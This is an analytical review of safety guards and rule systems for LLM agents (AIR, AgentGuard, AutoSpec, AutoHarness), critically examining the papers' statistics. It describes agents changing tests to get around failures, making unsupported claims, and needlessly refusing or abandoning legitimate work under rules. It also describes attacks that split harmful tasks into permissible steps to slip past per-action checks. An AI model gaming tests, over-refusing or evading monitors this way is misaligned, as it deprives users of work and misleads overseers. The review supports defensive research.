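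In AIR, the agent writes a new rule after an incident, and AIR uses it to block similar plans. Xiao and colleagues ran 100 coding tasks three times, adding or revising rules after each incident, and the number of incidents fell from 54 to 6 and then to 0. For the household robot, it fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2. Each round used the same tasks, so these results show that the rules prevent repeats but not how they perform on new tasks. Rules also change only after incidents, so the procedure will not narrow a new rule that is so broad it blocks safe plans too.

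### Fifteen rules from 461 failures

Dai and Wang (2027), in *AGENTGUARD*, derive rules from a much larger number of examples. They began with 461 recorded failures of coding agents, in each of which reviewers had already identified one faulty action. From each failure they extracted a candidate rule with five fields. Their simplified example concerns an agent that is asked to fix a bug and instead weakens the test that exposed it:

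| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| When | The task is to fix source code, and a test exposes the bug |
| Do not | Change the test to get around the failure |
| Unless | The task explicitly calls for correcting the test |
| Instead | Fix the code and run the test again |
| Apply at | Changing the project and validating the result |

The "Unless" field is meant to prevent false alarms, and "Instead" gives the agent a way to continue its task. Dai and Wang then removed duplicates, merged narrow rules into general ones where this would not restrict any more legitimate work, and kept rules separate if they called for different responses, which left 15 rules. They checked each rule against written criteria, such as whether an agent can recognise the situation before it acts. They did not score rival versions on test runs, so AgentGuard's rules were written without a search.

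AgentGuard's rules are instructions to the agent. Before using a tool, the agent identifies the kind of work involved and loads the relevant rules into its context. AgentGuard does not intercept actions or change the agent's permissions, so the agent can still break a rule it has read.

Dai and Wang tested the rules on 100 tasks that had not been used to write them. Each task had several steps, one of which was a trap, such as an unsafe request or a reference to a missing file. Claude Code, running Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5, attempted every task three times with the rules and three times without them.

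| Outcome | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|
| At least one abnormal action | 69.0% | 26.7% |
| Trap handled correctly | 25.0% | 62.7% |
| All feasible legitimate work completed | 49.0% | 42.0% |
| Some legitimate work needlessly refused or abandoned | 0% | 19.3% |
| Complete success | 21.7% | 35.0% |

An "abnormal" action is one that exceeds the task, damages the project or its environment, handles a failure unsafely, or leads to a claim that the evidence does not support. Complete success requires no abnormal action, a correct response to the trap, and completion of all feasible legitimate work. The rules raised the rate of complete success by 13.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 21.7. They also made the agent give up too easily. It needlessly refused or abandoned legitimate work in 58 of 300 guarded runs, often because it did not resume the rest of the task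 after dealing with the trap. Completed legitimate work fell from 49% to 42%, but this could be due to chance.

In 33 of the 100 tasks, the agent behaved abnormally both with and without the rules. The rules' miss rate can't be calculated from these failures, because there may have been no rule for the situation, or the agent may have failed to load the rule or ignored it.

The comparison has two other weaknesses. The reviewers who judged the runs could see which ones included the rules, and this may have influenced their verdicts. Their close agreement does not rule this out, because they could all have shared the same bias. And since every task contained a trap, the test does not measure how often the rules would make an agent refuse ordinary work.

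### What explicit rules can express

A rule can enforce a requirement only if someone can state it precisely enough for a program to check. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined how often this is possible by reviewing 80 benchmarks for agent security and safety. Of these, 61% gave the agent no safety requirements, and another 24% gave only broad goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the word.

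They then broke three sets of requirements into individual requirements and asked whether ordinary program code could enforce each one. Two sets came from existing benchmarks: τ²-Bench, which tests an airline's customer-service agent, and CAR-bench, which tests a voice assistant in a car. Language models wrote the third set, for an assistant that handles medical records.

| Policy | Requirements that code can enforce |
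|---|---|
| Airline | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| Car assistant | 17 of 18 (94%) |
| Medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) |
| Total | 93 of 126 (74%) |

Of the 93 enforceable requirements, 88 needed only simple mechanisms. Most of these mechanisms check a tool call, for instance by confirming that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it. Others include fixed message templates and confirmation prompts that the software issues itself. The remaining five requirements, all in the medical policy, needed more elaborate methods that track the order of events or the flow of information.

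The 74% applies to agents with a narrow job and a precise policy. Excluding the medical policy, which no hospital wrote, raises the share to 86%. The share would probably be much lower for an agent with shell access, because its possible tasks are too varied to list. None of the five benchmarks with checkable rules for an agent's whole job involved a general-purpose agent.

Hong and colleagues sort the requirements that code could not enforce into four groups:

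- **Manner.** A medical assistant must remain neutral in tone.
- **Truthfulness.** The airline agent must not provide information that neither the user nor its tools supplied.
- **Procedure.** The airline agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense.** The airline agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, but a program cannot easily tell what counts as asking.

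An engineer can sometimes replace such a requirement with a cruder one that code can check, but the cruder rule causes more false alarms. For the compensation rule, Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer replies with exactly the word "compensation". This would block the tools even for a customer who wrote "I'd like some compensation, please".

In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that checks on individual actions failed against attacks that divide a harmful task into permissible steps. AgentSpec's predicates can read the whole trace, so a rule could in principle catch such a sequence, but only if its author had anticipated it.

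Hong and colleagues also ran the agents with and without the enforceable checks, keeping the full policy in the prompt both times. Without the checks, GPT-5 broke at least one enforceable requirement in 20% of airline tasks, 21% of car tasks and 23% of medical tasks. With the checks, the rate was zero. This result was guaranteed because the same code defined violations and blocked them, so a badly written check would have gone unnoticed. CAR-bench's own policy score, which rose from 0.83 to 0.97 with the checks, is more informative because it covers the whole policy and relies partly on a separate model as judge.

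The checks did not make the agents less useful. GPT-5's success rate rose from 0.68 to 0.70 on airline tasks, from 0.59 to 0.72 on car tasks and from 0.59 to 0.67 on medical tasks. The airline difference is only one task out of 50, but the other two are statistically significant. Success probably rose because a blocked call returned an error message naming the broken requirement, so the agent could try a permitted alternative. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) also found that checks before tool calls can raise task success, because a forbidden action may corrupt the records and make the task impossible to complete. But *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) found no significant effect from its rule-based checks on τ²-Bench, so the benefit may depend on which rules the engineers choose and how often the agent would otherwise break them.

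## AutoSpec: repairing expert rules from labelled traces

AutoSpec edits existing rules, such as those written in AgentSpec, when labelled traces show errors. It outputs a new set of rules in the same readable form.

### The repair loop

AutoSpec needs the current rules, a set of labelled traces and a library of predicates. It repeats four steps:

1. Run the rules on every labelled trace and collect the misses and false alarms.
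2. Pass these errors to ILASP, an existing logic-learning program, which looks for a short combination of predicates that is true of the misses and not of the false alarms.
3. Use those predicates to edit the rules in several ways, which produces a batch of candidates.
4. Score every candidate on all the labelled traces, and keep the best one if it scores higher than the current rules.

The loop ends when the score reaches a target, no errors remain, no candidate improves on the current rules, or a fixed number of rounds has passed.

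AutoSpec uses four kinds of edit. In the table, φ stands for a rule's existing conditions, *p* for a single predicate and ψ for the conditions of a new rule.

| Edit | Before | After | Error it can remove | Error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | φ | φ ∧ *p* | False alarm | Miss |
| Add an exception | φ | φ ∧ ¬*p* | False alarm | Miss |
| Add a branch | φ | φ, plus a separate rule ψ | Miss | False alarm |
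| Relax | φ ∧ *p* | φ | Miss | False alarm |

An edit that fixes one kind of error can cause the other, so some candidates combine several edits. For example, a new branch may catch a missed trace but also flag safe ones, and an exception then stops the rule from flagging the safe ones. AutoSpec also builds branches for the remaining misses, using combinations of predicates that are true of few safe traces.

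AutoSpec picks the candidate with the highest F1. It breaks ties by higher precision, then fewer unresolved errors, then fewer rules. Suppose 10 traces are unsafe. A guard with no misses and five false alarms has an F1 of 0.8, and so does a guard with two misses and two false alarms. AutoSpec would pick the guard with two misses because its precision is 0.80 rather than 0.67. The number of rules matters only when the other three measures are equal, so AutoSpec will add a rule for even the smallest gain in F1.

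### Two repairs to a network rule

Ma and colleagues illustrate the loop with a rule that blocks every network call:

net_call(*e*)

They apply it to 10 unsafe and 15 safe traces. It wrongly flags nine safe scripts that run a package manager, a program that downloads and installs software. One predicate in the library, `pkg_mgr`, is true of these scripts, so AutoSpec adds it as an exception:

net_call(*e*) ∧ ¬pkg_mgr(*e*)

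This raises the precision to 0.75, but the guard still misses one unsafe trace. The script in that trace steals credentials and reaches the network by launching another program, so `net_call` is false. In the second round, AutoSpec adds a branch for events that read credentials and contact an outside host:

(net_call(*e*) ∧ ¬pkg_mgr(*e*)) ∨ (rd_cred(*e*) ∧ ext_host(*e*))

The published example gives only some of the counts, but the rest can be calculated if the exception clears all nine false alarms and the new branch causes none. With nine unsafe traces caught, a precision of 0.75 means three false alarms remain.

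| Rules | Caught | Misses | False alarms | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original rule | 9 | 1 | 12 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| With the exception | 9 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| With the exception and the branch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.87 |

The exception can also let the agent install a malicious package, a case missing from these 25 traces. Such an install makes both `net_call` and `pkg_mgr` true, so the guard allows the command unless it also reads credentials and contacts an outside host. AutoSpec could correct this only after someone labelled such a trace as unsafe.

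The new branch has a different problem, because a rule fires only if all its predicates are true of the same event. A single script that reads a password file and uploads it would meet this requirement, but Ma and colleagues describe the two predicates as holding at different steps of the missed trace. If so, the branch would not fire on that trace, and the guard would still miss the theft. The repair would need a predicate that looks back through the trace, such as "the agent has already read credentials". AgentSpec allows such predicates, but someone has to write them.

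### How ILASP chooses predicates

Inductive logic programming (ILP) can learn from few examples, which suits guards because labelled traces are scarce. In *Using ILP to Learn AppArmor Policies*, Brodschelm and Gelderie applied it to the related problem of learning access-control policies for AppArmor, a Linux security system. They chose it partly because most machine learning needs many examples and gives no guarantees.

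Law, Russo and Broda (2020) explain in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs* that an ILASP task includes background knowledge, examples and a mode bias. The mode bias specifies which predicates may appear in a rule and how they may be combined. ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules, or hypothesis, that fits all the examples. Cropper, Evans and Law (2019) point out in *Inductive general game playing* that not all such systems guarantee the shortest hypothesis.

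In AutoSpec, the background knowledge is a list of facts about which predicates are true of which events in each trace. The misses are the positive examples and the false alarms are the negative ones. The hypothesis is one or more groups of predicates, and it covers a trace if all the predicates in at least one group are true of the same event.

For the second round of the network example, Ma and colleagues show three traces:

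| Trace | net_call | rd_cred | ext_host | pkg_mgr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of credentials (miss) | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Package script (false alarm) | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Package script (false alarm) | Yes | No | No | Yes |

AutoSpec reports that ILASP learns `rd_cred ∧ ext_host`. But `rd_cred` alone and `ext_host` alone are both shorter, and each also separates the miss from the false alarms. The examples would need two more safe traces to make the conjunction the shortest answer, one that reads credentials without contacting an outside host and one that contacts an outside host without reading credentials.

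AutoSpec sends ILASP only the current errors. Suppose the guard correctly allows an agent to read a password and log in to a local database. ILASP does not receive that trace, because it is not an error, and may suggest blocking every read of credentials. This mistake would appear in step 4, when AutoSpec tests the candidate on all the labelled traces. ILASP therefore only proposes predicates, and AutoSpec accepts or rejects them based on the score.

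AutoSpec ranks ILASP's suggestions by the number of misses each would fix minus the number of false alarms it would add. It also lowers the rank of predicates that the rules already contain, because ILASP otherwise tends to propose them again.

ILASP also has a counterexample loop. The version that Law and colleagues call ILASP2i starts with an empty hypothesis and looks for an example that the hypothesis gets wrong. It then finds the shortest hypothesis that fits this example, checks it against the others, and adds the next failure to its working set. Many examples require the same rule, so the working set often stays small. On tasks with hundreds of examples, this made ILASP more than 100 times faster. Later versions also work out which rules a hypothesis must contain to fit a difficult example, which excludes many hypotheses at once.

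The number of permitted rules remains a bottleneck, because the versions of ILASP that Law and colleagues describe list every permitted rule before searching. The 3.5 billion conjunctions over 20 predicates are far too many to list, but only 1,350 of them use one to three predicates with no negation. AutoSpec's run on the robot traces, including every call to ILASP, took 11.8 seconds, so AutoSpec probably considered only short conjunctions.

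ILASP can also tolerate wrong labels. A user can attach a penalty to each example, and ILASP minimises the length of the hypothesis plus the penalties for the examples that the hypothesis gets wrong. If fitting a suspicious example would take three more predicates and its penalty is 2, ILASP ignores the example. Ma and colleagues describe a stricter task, in which the hypothesis must match every miss and no false alarm. A mislabelled trace then influences the hypothesis as much as a correctly labelled one. AutoSpec's own score cannot correct for this, because it uses the same labels and does not weigh the length of the rules against the number of errors.

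### Results on code and household robots

Ma and colleagues drew the 91 unsafe code traces from RedCode-Exec, taking at most four from each of its 25 categories, and had OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex write the 100 safe ones. The 100 robot traces come from SafeAgentBench, a benchmark of household tasks.

The paper compares AutoSpec with four alternatives. The first was the expert-written AgentSpec rules without repair. The second was a language model that classified traces after reading five safe and five unsafe examples. The third replaced ILASP in AutoSpec with a count of how many errors each predicate covered, and used that count to order the predicates. The fourth made random edits to the rules and kept the best result.

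| Traces | Guard | Precision | Recall | F1 | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 31 | 1 |
| Code | Model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0 | 12 |
| Code | AutoSpec without ILASP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 0 | 26 |
| Code | Random edits | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 32 | 1 |
| Code | AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 2 | 0 |
| Robot | Expert rules | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
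| Robot | Model classifier | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 | 9 | 4 |
| Robot | AutoSpec without ILASP | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 | 26 |
| Robot | Random edits | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 | 0 | 35 |
| Robot | AutoSpec | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 | 4 | 3 |

AutoSpec corrected opposite weaknesses in the expert rules for code and for robots. The code rules caught nearly all the unsafe traces but raised 31 false alarms, while the robot rules raised no false alarms but missed two-thirds of the unsafe traces.

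The robot counts match the full data set of 52 unsafe and 48 safe traces, so they can be converted to error rates by arithmetic:

| Guard on robot traces | Miss rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 35 of 52 (67%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| AutoSpec without ILASP | 26 of 52 (50%) | 0 of 48 (0%) |
| Model classifier | 4 of 52 (8%) | 9 of 48 (19%) |
| AutoSpec | 3 of 52 (6%) | 4 of 48 (8%) |

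AutoSpec removed 32 of the expert rules' 35 misses but added four false alarms. Its advantage over the classifier is much less certain. The two differ by one miss and five false alarms, and the 95% Wilson intervals for their false-alarm rates overlap (3% to 20% for AutoSpec, 10% to 32% for the classifier). AutoSpec also had more to learn from, since the classifier had only ten labelled traces.

The same conversion isn't possible for the code results, because the number of safe traces in the test is unpublished. That number is at least 32, because the random edits flagged that many, and at most 100, so the expert rules' false-alarm rate was at least 31%.

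In a user study by Ma and colleagues, ten practitioners rated AutoSpec's rules easier to understand than the classifier's explanations (4.97 against 3.45 out of 5), easier to modify, and more trustworthy.

### What each part of the search contributes

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of AutoSpec one at a time and scored each version on the code traces, the same traces that guided the search.

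| Version | F1 | Rounds | Candidates tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.98 | 4 | 319 |
| Without ILASP | 0.20 | 2 | 197 |
| Without special branches for remaining misses | 0.97 | 6 | 677 |
| With single edits only | 0.72 | 10 | 300 |

The paper's claim of "up to 4.8×" higher F1 comes from this comparison of AutoSpec with and without ILASP (0.980 / 0.203). These runs started from a minimal rule that fired on nothing, so the search had to find every useful predicate itself. The robot runs started from the expert rules, which is how Ma and colleagues intend AutoSpec to be used, and reached an F1 of 0.933 with ILASP and 0.758 without it, a ratio of 1.2.

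The low score with single edits shows how a greedy search can get stuck. Suppose a guard catches eight of ten unsafe traces with no false alarms, for an F1 of 0.89. A new branch would catch the other two but flag six safe traces, lowering the F1 to 0.77. AutoSpec would reject that edit, even if an exception could then remove all six false alarms and raise the F1 to 1. If it tested the branch and the exception together, it could accept both.

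Ma and colleagues do not compare AutoSpec with a standard rule learner, such as a decision tree or RIPPER, a program that learns if-then rules from labelled data. They argue that a decision tree would replace the existing rules instead of making traceable edits to them. This is a reasonable argument for AutoSpec's design, but it does not show that AutoSpec's rules are more accurate. The comparison would have taken little computation, since there were at most 24 predicates and 191 traces.

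### Were the test traces new?

The main results are supposed to measure how the rules perform on traces that the search did not use. The robot counts above and arithmetic on the other published figures both cast doubt on whether they do.

AutoSpec's results for code appear to come from different traces than the baselines' results. The expert rules missed one unsafe trace and had a recall of 0.974, which implies 38 unsafe traces (37/38 = 0.974), and the other three baselines' figures also imply 38. AutoSpec missed none and raised two false alarms, so its precision of 0.960 implies 48 unsafe traces (48/50 = 0.960). With 38, its precision would have been 0.950 and its F1 0.974, though the difference from the reported F1 is tiny.

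AutoSpec's scores on the supposedly unseen traces are also identical to its scores on the traces that guided the search, at 0.980 for code and 0.933 for robots. Two matches to three decimal places are hard to explain as coincidence, so AutoSpec's rows in the main table most likely show its performance on the traces it learned from. This would also explain the count of 48 for code, since the refinement set could have contained 48 unsafe traces and the test set 38, for a total of 86 of the 91 available.

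In the baseline without ILASP, the search did worse on code than the unrepaired expert rules. Ma and colleagues attribute this to over-specialisation, meaning that the rules fitted the refinement traces too closely. However, they report the same precision (1.0) and recall (0.316) on those traces as on the test, which gives an F1 of 0.480 on both. The loop accepts only edits that raise the score on the refinement traces. If it started from the expert rules, it could have ended at 0.480 only if those rules scored lower than that on the refinement traces, although they scored 0.698 on the test. It may have started from the minimal rule instead, in which case the comparison exaggerates how much ILASP helps in repairing expert rules.

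### Better evidence from a 70/30 split

In a separate test, Ma and colleagues had AutoSpec learn from a random 70% of each data set, then scored the rules on the remaining 30%.

| Traces | F1 on the 70% | F1 on the 30% | Precision on the 30% | Recall on the 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 0.973 | 0.957 | 1.000 | 0.917 |
| Robot | 0.889 | 0.842 | 0.800 | 0.889 |

These are the best available estimates of AutoSpec's performance on new traces. The code rules still performed well. Their scores are consistent with catching 22 of 24 unsafe traces and raising no false alarms on about 33 safe ones, though the exact counts are unpublished. With so few safe traces, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, at 95% confidence.

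The robot result is weaker. The held-out 30% of the data set is only 30 traces, and two sets of counts fit the reported precision and recall. Either the rules caught 16 of 18 unsafe traces and falsely flagged 4 of 12 safe ones, or they caught 8 of 9 and falsely flagged 2 of 21. Just over half of all the traces are unsafe, so a random split is about 36 times as likely to contain 18 unsafe traces as 9. The false-alarm rate on new robot traces was therefore probably 33%, compared with 8% in the main results. With only 12 safe traces, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is 14% to 61%.

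AutoSpec's robot F1 of 0.842 is also lower than the classifier's 0.881 in the main table. The scores come from different traces, so they do not prove that the classifier is better, but they undermine the claim that AutoSpec beats it on robots. For code, AutoSpec's score on new traces is still well above the classifier's 0.813.

The split also provides little evidence about new kinds of danger. If a category has four unsafe code traces, the chance that all four fall in the 30% used for testing is under 1%. Almost every category in the test would therefore also have an example in the learning set.

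### How the traces and labels favour the rules

GPT-5.1-Codex was told to write safe programs that resembled the unsafe categories but did not trigger security predicates. If it had done this perfectly, no rule that required one of those predicates to be true could have raised a false alarm, and AutoSpec would only have needed enough predicates to cover the unsafe traces.

Ma and colleagues defend the safe traces by arguing that they mirror the unsafe categories, a deliberate choice to test for false alarms. The expert rules' 31 false alarms support this defence, because those safe programs must have triggered some predicates. The instructions may still have removed many difficult cases. In ordinary work, an agent legitimately deletes folders, reads system files and uploads data, and a guard has to distinguish these actions from dangerous ones that look almost the same.

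The search on code traces raised F1 from 0 to 0.815 in its first round. Ma and colleagues say this shows that the library contains highly discriminating predicates. The same jump would also be likely if the safe programs had been written to avoid those predicates. A test on recordings of ordinary programming sessions could show which explanation is right.

The robot labels may have made the task easier in another way. The labellers marked a trace as unsafe if, for example, the robot approached a danger zone without precautions, handled a fragile object with too much force, or carried liquid near electronics. The library has predicates for similar conditions, such as being near a danger zone, handling a fragile object and carrying liquid. AutoSpec would probably do worse on robot dangers that nobody anticipated when writing the predicates.

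### Limits of the predicate library

AutoSpec can recombine the predicates in its library but cannot create new ones. If no existing predicate distinguishes a disposable folder from a valuable one, labelling more traces will not help, because the search never receives the information that separates the two cases.

According to Ma and colleagues, the errors that remain when the loop stops show engineers where a new predicate would help. But a wrong label can leave the same kind of error, so someone has to inspect each case to decide whether to correct the label or write a predicate.

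None of the four edits changes a rule's trigger, and the code rules run only when the agent calls a Python tool. If the agent later gains a separate tool for shell commands, AutoSpec cannot extend those rules to cover it, however many dangerous shell commands people label. Ma and colleagues leave editing triggers for future work.

### The cost of a greedy search

AutoSpec does not guarantee the best possible rules, even for the traces it learns from. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this, explaining that the underlying problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case efficiently. They claim a weaker guarantee, that no single edit can improve the rules once the loop has stopped. This may not hold, because AutoSpec tests only the edits that its suggestions lead to, and it may stop because it has reached the target score or run out of rounds. The robot run ended at its limit of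 five rounds, and its F1 rose from 0.885 to 0.933 in the last round, so further improvement was quite possible.

*VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026), a later system that also repairs explicit rules from labelled feedback, suggests two changes to AutoSpec. In VEPA, a language model proposes the edits, and the search keeps several candidates, each with a different balance between fixing new errors and preserving decisions that were already correct. Replacing this search with a greedy one lowered F1 by 0.04, but the greedy version kept only the newest candidate, which is cruder than keeping the best, as AutoSpec does. VEPA's F1 also averages the scores for allowed and refused actions, so it is not comparable with AutoSpec's.

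The other change is to delay new rules until there is enough evidence for them. VEPA counts the labelled events that support or contradict each rule, and activates the rule only if a cautious estimate of its error rate is low enough. For example, if all error rates are equally likely at first and the estimate is a 95% upper bound, one supporting event gives a bound of 78%, and it takes 28 with no contradictions to bring it below 10%. Under such a requirement, a branch based on a single theft of credentials would remain inactive, whereas AutoSpec would use it immediately if it raised the F1.

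Waiting for evidence protects users from rules that fit one odd trace, but it delays protection against rare and serious dangers. In VEPA's tests, removing this requirement lowered F1 by 0.03. Nguyen and colleagues also flipped 10% of the labels at random, and VEPA still reached an F1 of about 0.81, compared with 0.77 for the better of two guards that store their lessons as text. Random flips are easier to withstand than the errors in real approval data, where people mostly mislabel dangerous actions as safe. Repeated errors in the same direction can add up to apparent evidence against a correct rule.

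## AutoHarness: tree search over code that checks an agent's moves

Unlike AutoSpec, which depends on people to label its traces, AutoHarness gets its labels from the games its agent plays. Lou and colleagues built it because language models often make illegal moves in games they can otherwise play. In a chess competition run by Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, illegal moves caused 78% of the losses of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

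Like a safety rule, a rule about legal moves forbids certain actions in certain situations. But every move in a game can be labelled correctly with almost no effort, so AutoHarness shows what a search for guard code can achieve when the labels contain no errors.

### The code and the refinement loop

For each game, Gemini 2.5 Flash writes two Python functions. `propose_action` reads the board as text and returns a move. `is_legal_action` reads the board and a move and returns true or false, so it is the guard. AutoHarness improves both functions in a loop:

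1. Run the code in ten parallel copies of the game for up to 1,000 steps, restarting any game that finishes. Stop a run if the code makes an illegal move or crashes.
2. Sample up to five of the failed steps and combine their error messages.
3. Give Gemini 2.5 Flash the code and the errors, and have it write a new version.
4. Choose which of the versions written so far to refine next.

The search ends when every move is legal or time runs out. Lou and colleagues describe three ways to use the resulting code:

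| Variant | How the agent chooses a move |
|---|---|
| Filter | The code generates a set of legal moves, and the language model ranks them |
| Verifier | The language model proposes a move, and the code checks it. After a rejection, the model tries again with a warning in its prompt |
| Whole policy | The code chooses the move, with no language model involved |

The verifier is closest to a guard for an ordinary agent, and most of the published results are for this variant.

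### Choosing which program to refine

Each version of the code is a node in a tree, and its parent is the version the model wrote it from. The value of a node, *h*, is the share of its moves that were legal. AutoHarness searches the tree with a method from *Code Repair with LLMs gives an Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), because a greedy search could waste many model calls on a high-scoring program that the model cannot fix.

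Let θ be the unknown probability that refining a program once will produce a version that passes every test. If the model has already refined the program *N* times without success, the method represents its uncertainty about θ as

θ ~ Beta(1 + *Ch*, 1 + *C*(1 − *h*) + *N*)

A Beta distribution describes how plausible each value between 0 and 1 is, and the constant *C* sets the weight of *h*. Thompson sampling draws one random value of θ for each program and refines the program with the highest draw. The new version joins the pool with *N* = 0. Unlike Monte Carlo tree search, the method does not work down from the root or pass results back up the tree.

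The mean of the distribution is (1 + *Ch*)/(2 + *C* + *N*), so every failed refinement lowers it. (The published formula for the mean has 2*C* in place of *C*, which does not follow from the distribution.)

Suppose 80% of one program's moves are legal, but the model has refined it ten times without success. Another program scores only 60%, but the model has never refined it. Tang and colleagues found that *C* = 20 worked well, and with that value the two distributions are:

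| Program | Distribution of θ | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| 80% legal, refined ten times | Beta(17, 15) | 0.53 |
| 60% legal, never refined | Beta(13, 9) | 0.59 |

The weaker program gets the higher draw about two times in three. If the model had not yet refined either program, the stronger one would have a mean of 0.77 and get the higher draw about nine times in ten. The stronger program's mean falls below the weaker one's only after seven failures.

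Lou and colleagues set their "heuristic weight" to 1. If this is the same constant as *C*, the score has much less influence on their search. The 80% program would start with a mean of 0.60 and drop to 0.45 after one failure, below the other program's 0.53. The search would therefore spread across many programs.

In Tang and colleagues' own tests, their method needed 1.1 to 5 times fewer model calls than the best alternatives on hard problems, but saved nothing on the easiest programming problems. Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Make Every Expansion Count*, compared several methods on the same 5,001 trees of program repairs. Thompson sampling needed 14.9 attempts on average to find a working program, while random choice needed 16.5 and always refining the best program needed 17.0. A small model trained to read both the error messages and the proposed edits needed 11.5, so a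 program's score leaves out much of the useful information. Lou and colleagues do not compare their tree search with a simpler search, so its contribution to AutoHarness is unknown.

### Results on 145 games

The games come from TextArena, a collection of text-based games. Lou and colleagues used all of its one-player and two-player games except nine that involve free-form dialogue. They removed the lists of available moves that some games print, because the code could have copied them.

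They then tested the finished code in new runs of 1,000 steps, with ten random seeds per game. Every move was legal in all 145 games. For the 32 games they chose for further tests, the search took 14.5 iterations on average. Of these games, 19 needed fewer than ten iterations, while chess needed 64. The number of iterations probably depends heavily on luck, since the board game Breakthrough took 2 in its standard version and 136 on a small board.

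In the 16 two-player games, Gemini 2.5 Flash with the verifier won 56.3% of its matches against the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro and lost 38.2%. It also won 64.8% of its matches against Flash without the verifier. In the 16 one-player games, where the reward is at most 1, the verifier raised Flash's average reward from 0.673 to 0.745, while Pro averaged 0.707.

For the whole-policy variant, the researchers added the game's reward *r* to the score. A program scored 0 if it made an illegal move and 0.5 + 0.5*r* otherwise. The search took 89.4 iterations on average, and the resulting programs earned an average reward of 0.870 on the one-player games. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, set to high reasoning, earned 0.844. The code's lead comes from a single game, Peg Jump, where it scored 1.000 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.429. On the other 15 games, GPT-5.2 was slightly ahead, 0.872 to 0.861. But the code costs almost nothing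 to run, while the tests of GPT-5.2 cost about $640.

### Illegal moves that the checker let through

Lou and colleagues state that their code prevents all illegal moves in the 145 games. That is true of the test runs, but their appendix also gives the share of legal moves when Gemini 2.5 Flash played the one-player games with the verifier. This share was below 100% in 7 of the 16 games. The four with the most illegal moves were:

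| Game | Legal moves without the checker | Legal moves with the checker | Implied miss rate of the checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fifteen Puzzle | 84.7% | 96.6% | 20% |
| Rush Hour | 82.2% | 97.2% | 13% |
| Peg Jump | 68.0% | 98.3% | 4% |
| Sokoban | 91.9% | 98.5% | 17% |

The last column is a rough calculation. It assumes that the model proposes illegal moves as often as it does without a checker, that the checker accepts all legal moves, and that every illegal move in the game is one that the checker wrongly accepted. If *q* is the share of proposed moves that are illegal and *m* is the miss rate, the share of accepted moves that are illegal is

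*qm* / (*qm* + 1 − *q*)

For the Fifteen Puzzle, *q* is 15.3% and 3.4% of accepted moves are illegal, which gives a miss rate of about 20%. The legal-move rate of 96.6% may therefore make this checker look much better than it is, because most of the model's proposals were legal anyway.

The paper does not explain these illegal moves. One likely cause is that the moves came from different sources in training and in play. During training, `propose_action` chose them, and the test runs seem to have worked the same way. If that function makes only legal moves, the search can end without testing `is_legal_action` on an illegal one, and even a checker that accepts every move would pass. For Peg Jump, the search ended after one iteration. In actual play, the language model proposes the moves, and the checker is run on the model's mistakes for the first time.

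The whole-policy results fit this explanation, since that code chose its own moves and all of them were legal in all 16 games. But the verifier may also have a retry limit, after which the agent plays a move the checker has rejected. If so, the true miss rates are lower than those in the table.

*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) reports a similar gap between testing and play. Language models wrote code for the rules of a board game, and a test compared this code with the real game on randomly played matches. One rule decided only 2.5% of random matches but about half of the matches between competent players. Code that omitted this rule could pass the test, but an agent that planned its moves with such code won only 40.4% of its matches, compared with 49.5% when both sides had the correct rules.

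The chance that *N* random matches never trigger such a rule is (1 − 0.025)ᴺ, or 78% for 10 matches and 8% for 100. A guard's test runs can miss a rare danger for the same reason, especially if the deployed agent encounters that danger more often than the tested agent did.

### Legal moves that the checker rejects

Suppose a chess checker omits the rule for *en passant*, a special pawn capture. The language model proposes this capture when it is legal, the checker rejects it, and the model plays another legal move instead. The checker has raised a false alarm, but the legal-move rate is still 100%.

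AutoHarness's published rule for refining the code has the same gap:

| Checker's verdict | Actual status | Result | Functions refined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Legal | Correct | None |
| Legal | Illegal | Miss | Both |
| Illegal | Illegal | Correct | `propose_action` only |
| Illegal | Legal | False alarm | No rule given |

When the verifier is in use, the agent never plays a rejected move, so the game cannot show that the move was legal. The third row implies, however, that the game judged at least some of the moves the checker rejected during training. Lou and colleagues could have counted false alarms among those moves, but neither the paper nor its appendix gives a count.

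*AutoHarness* removed the lists of available moves from its games, but these lists would have provided another way to count false alarms. The original chess text lists all 20 legal opening moves, so a checker that rejected one of them would have a false-alarm rate of 5% in that position. An overlapping team at Google DeepMind had already used such information in *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025). They recorded the legal actions at each step of their training games and tested whether the synthesised code agreed. Code that wrongly rules out a legal move can fail this test.

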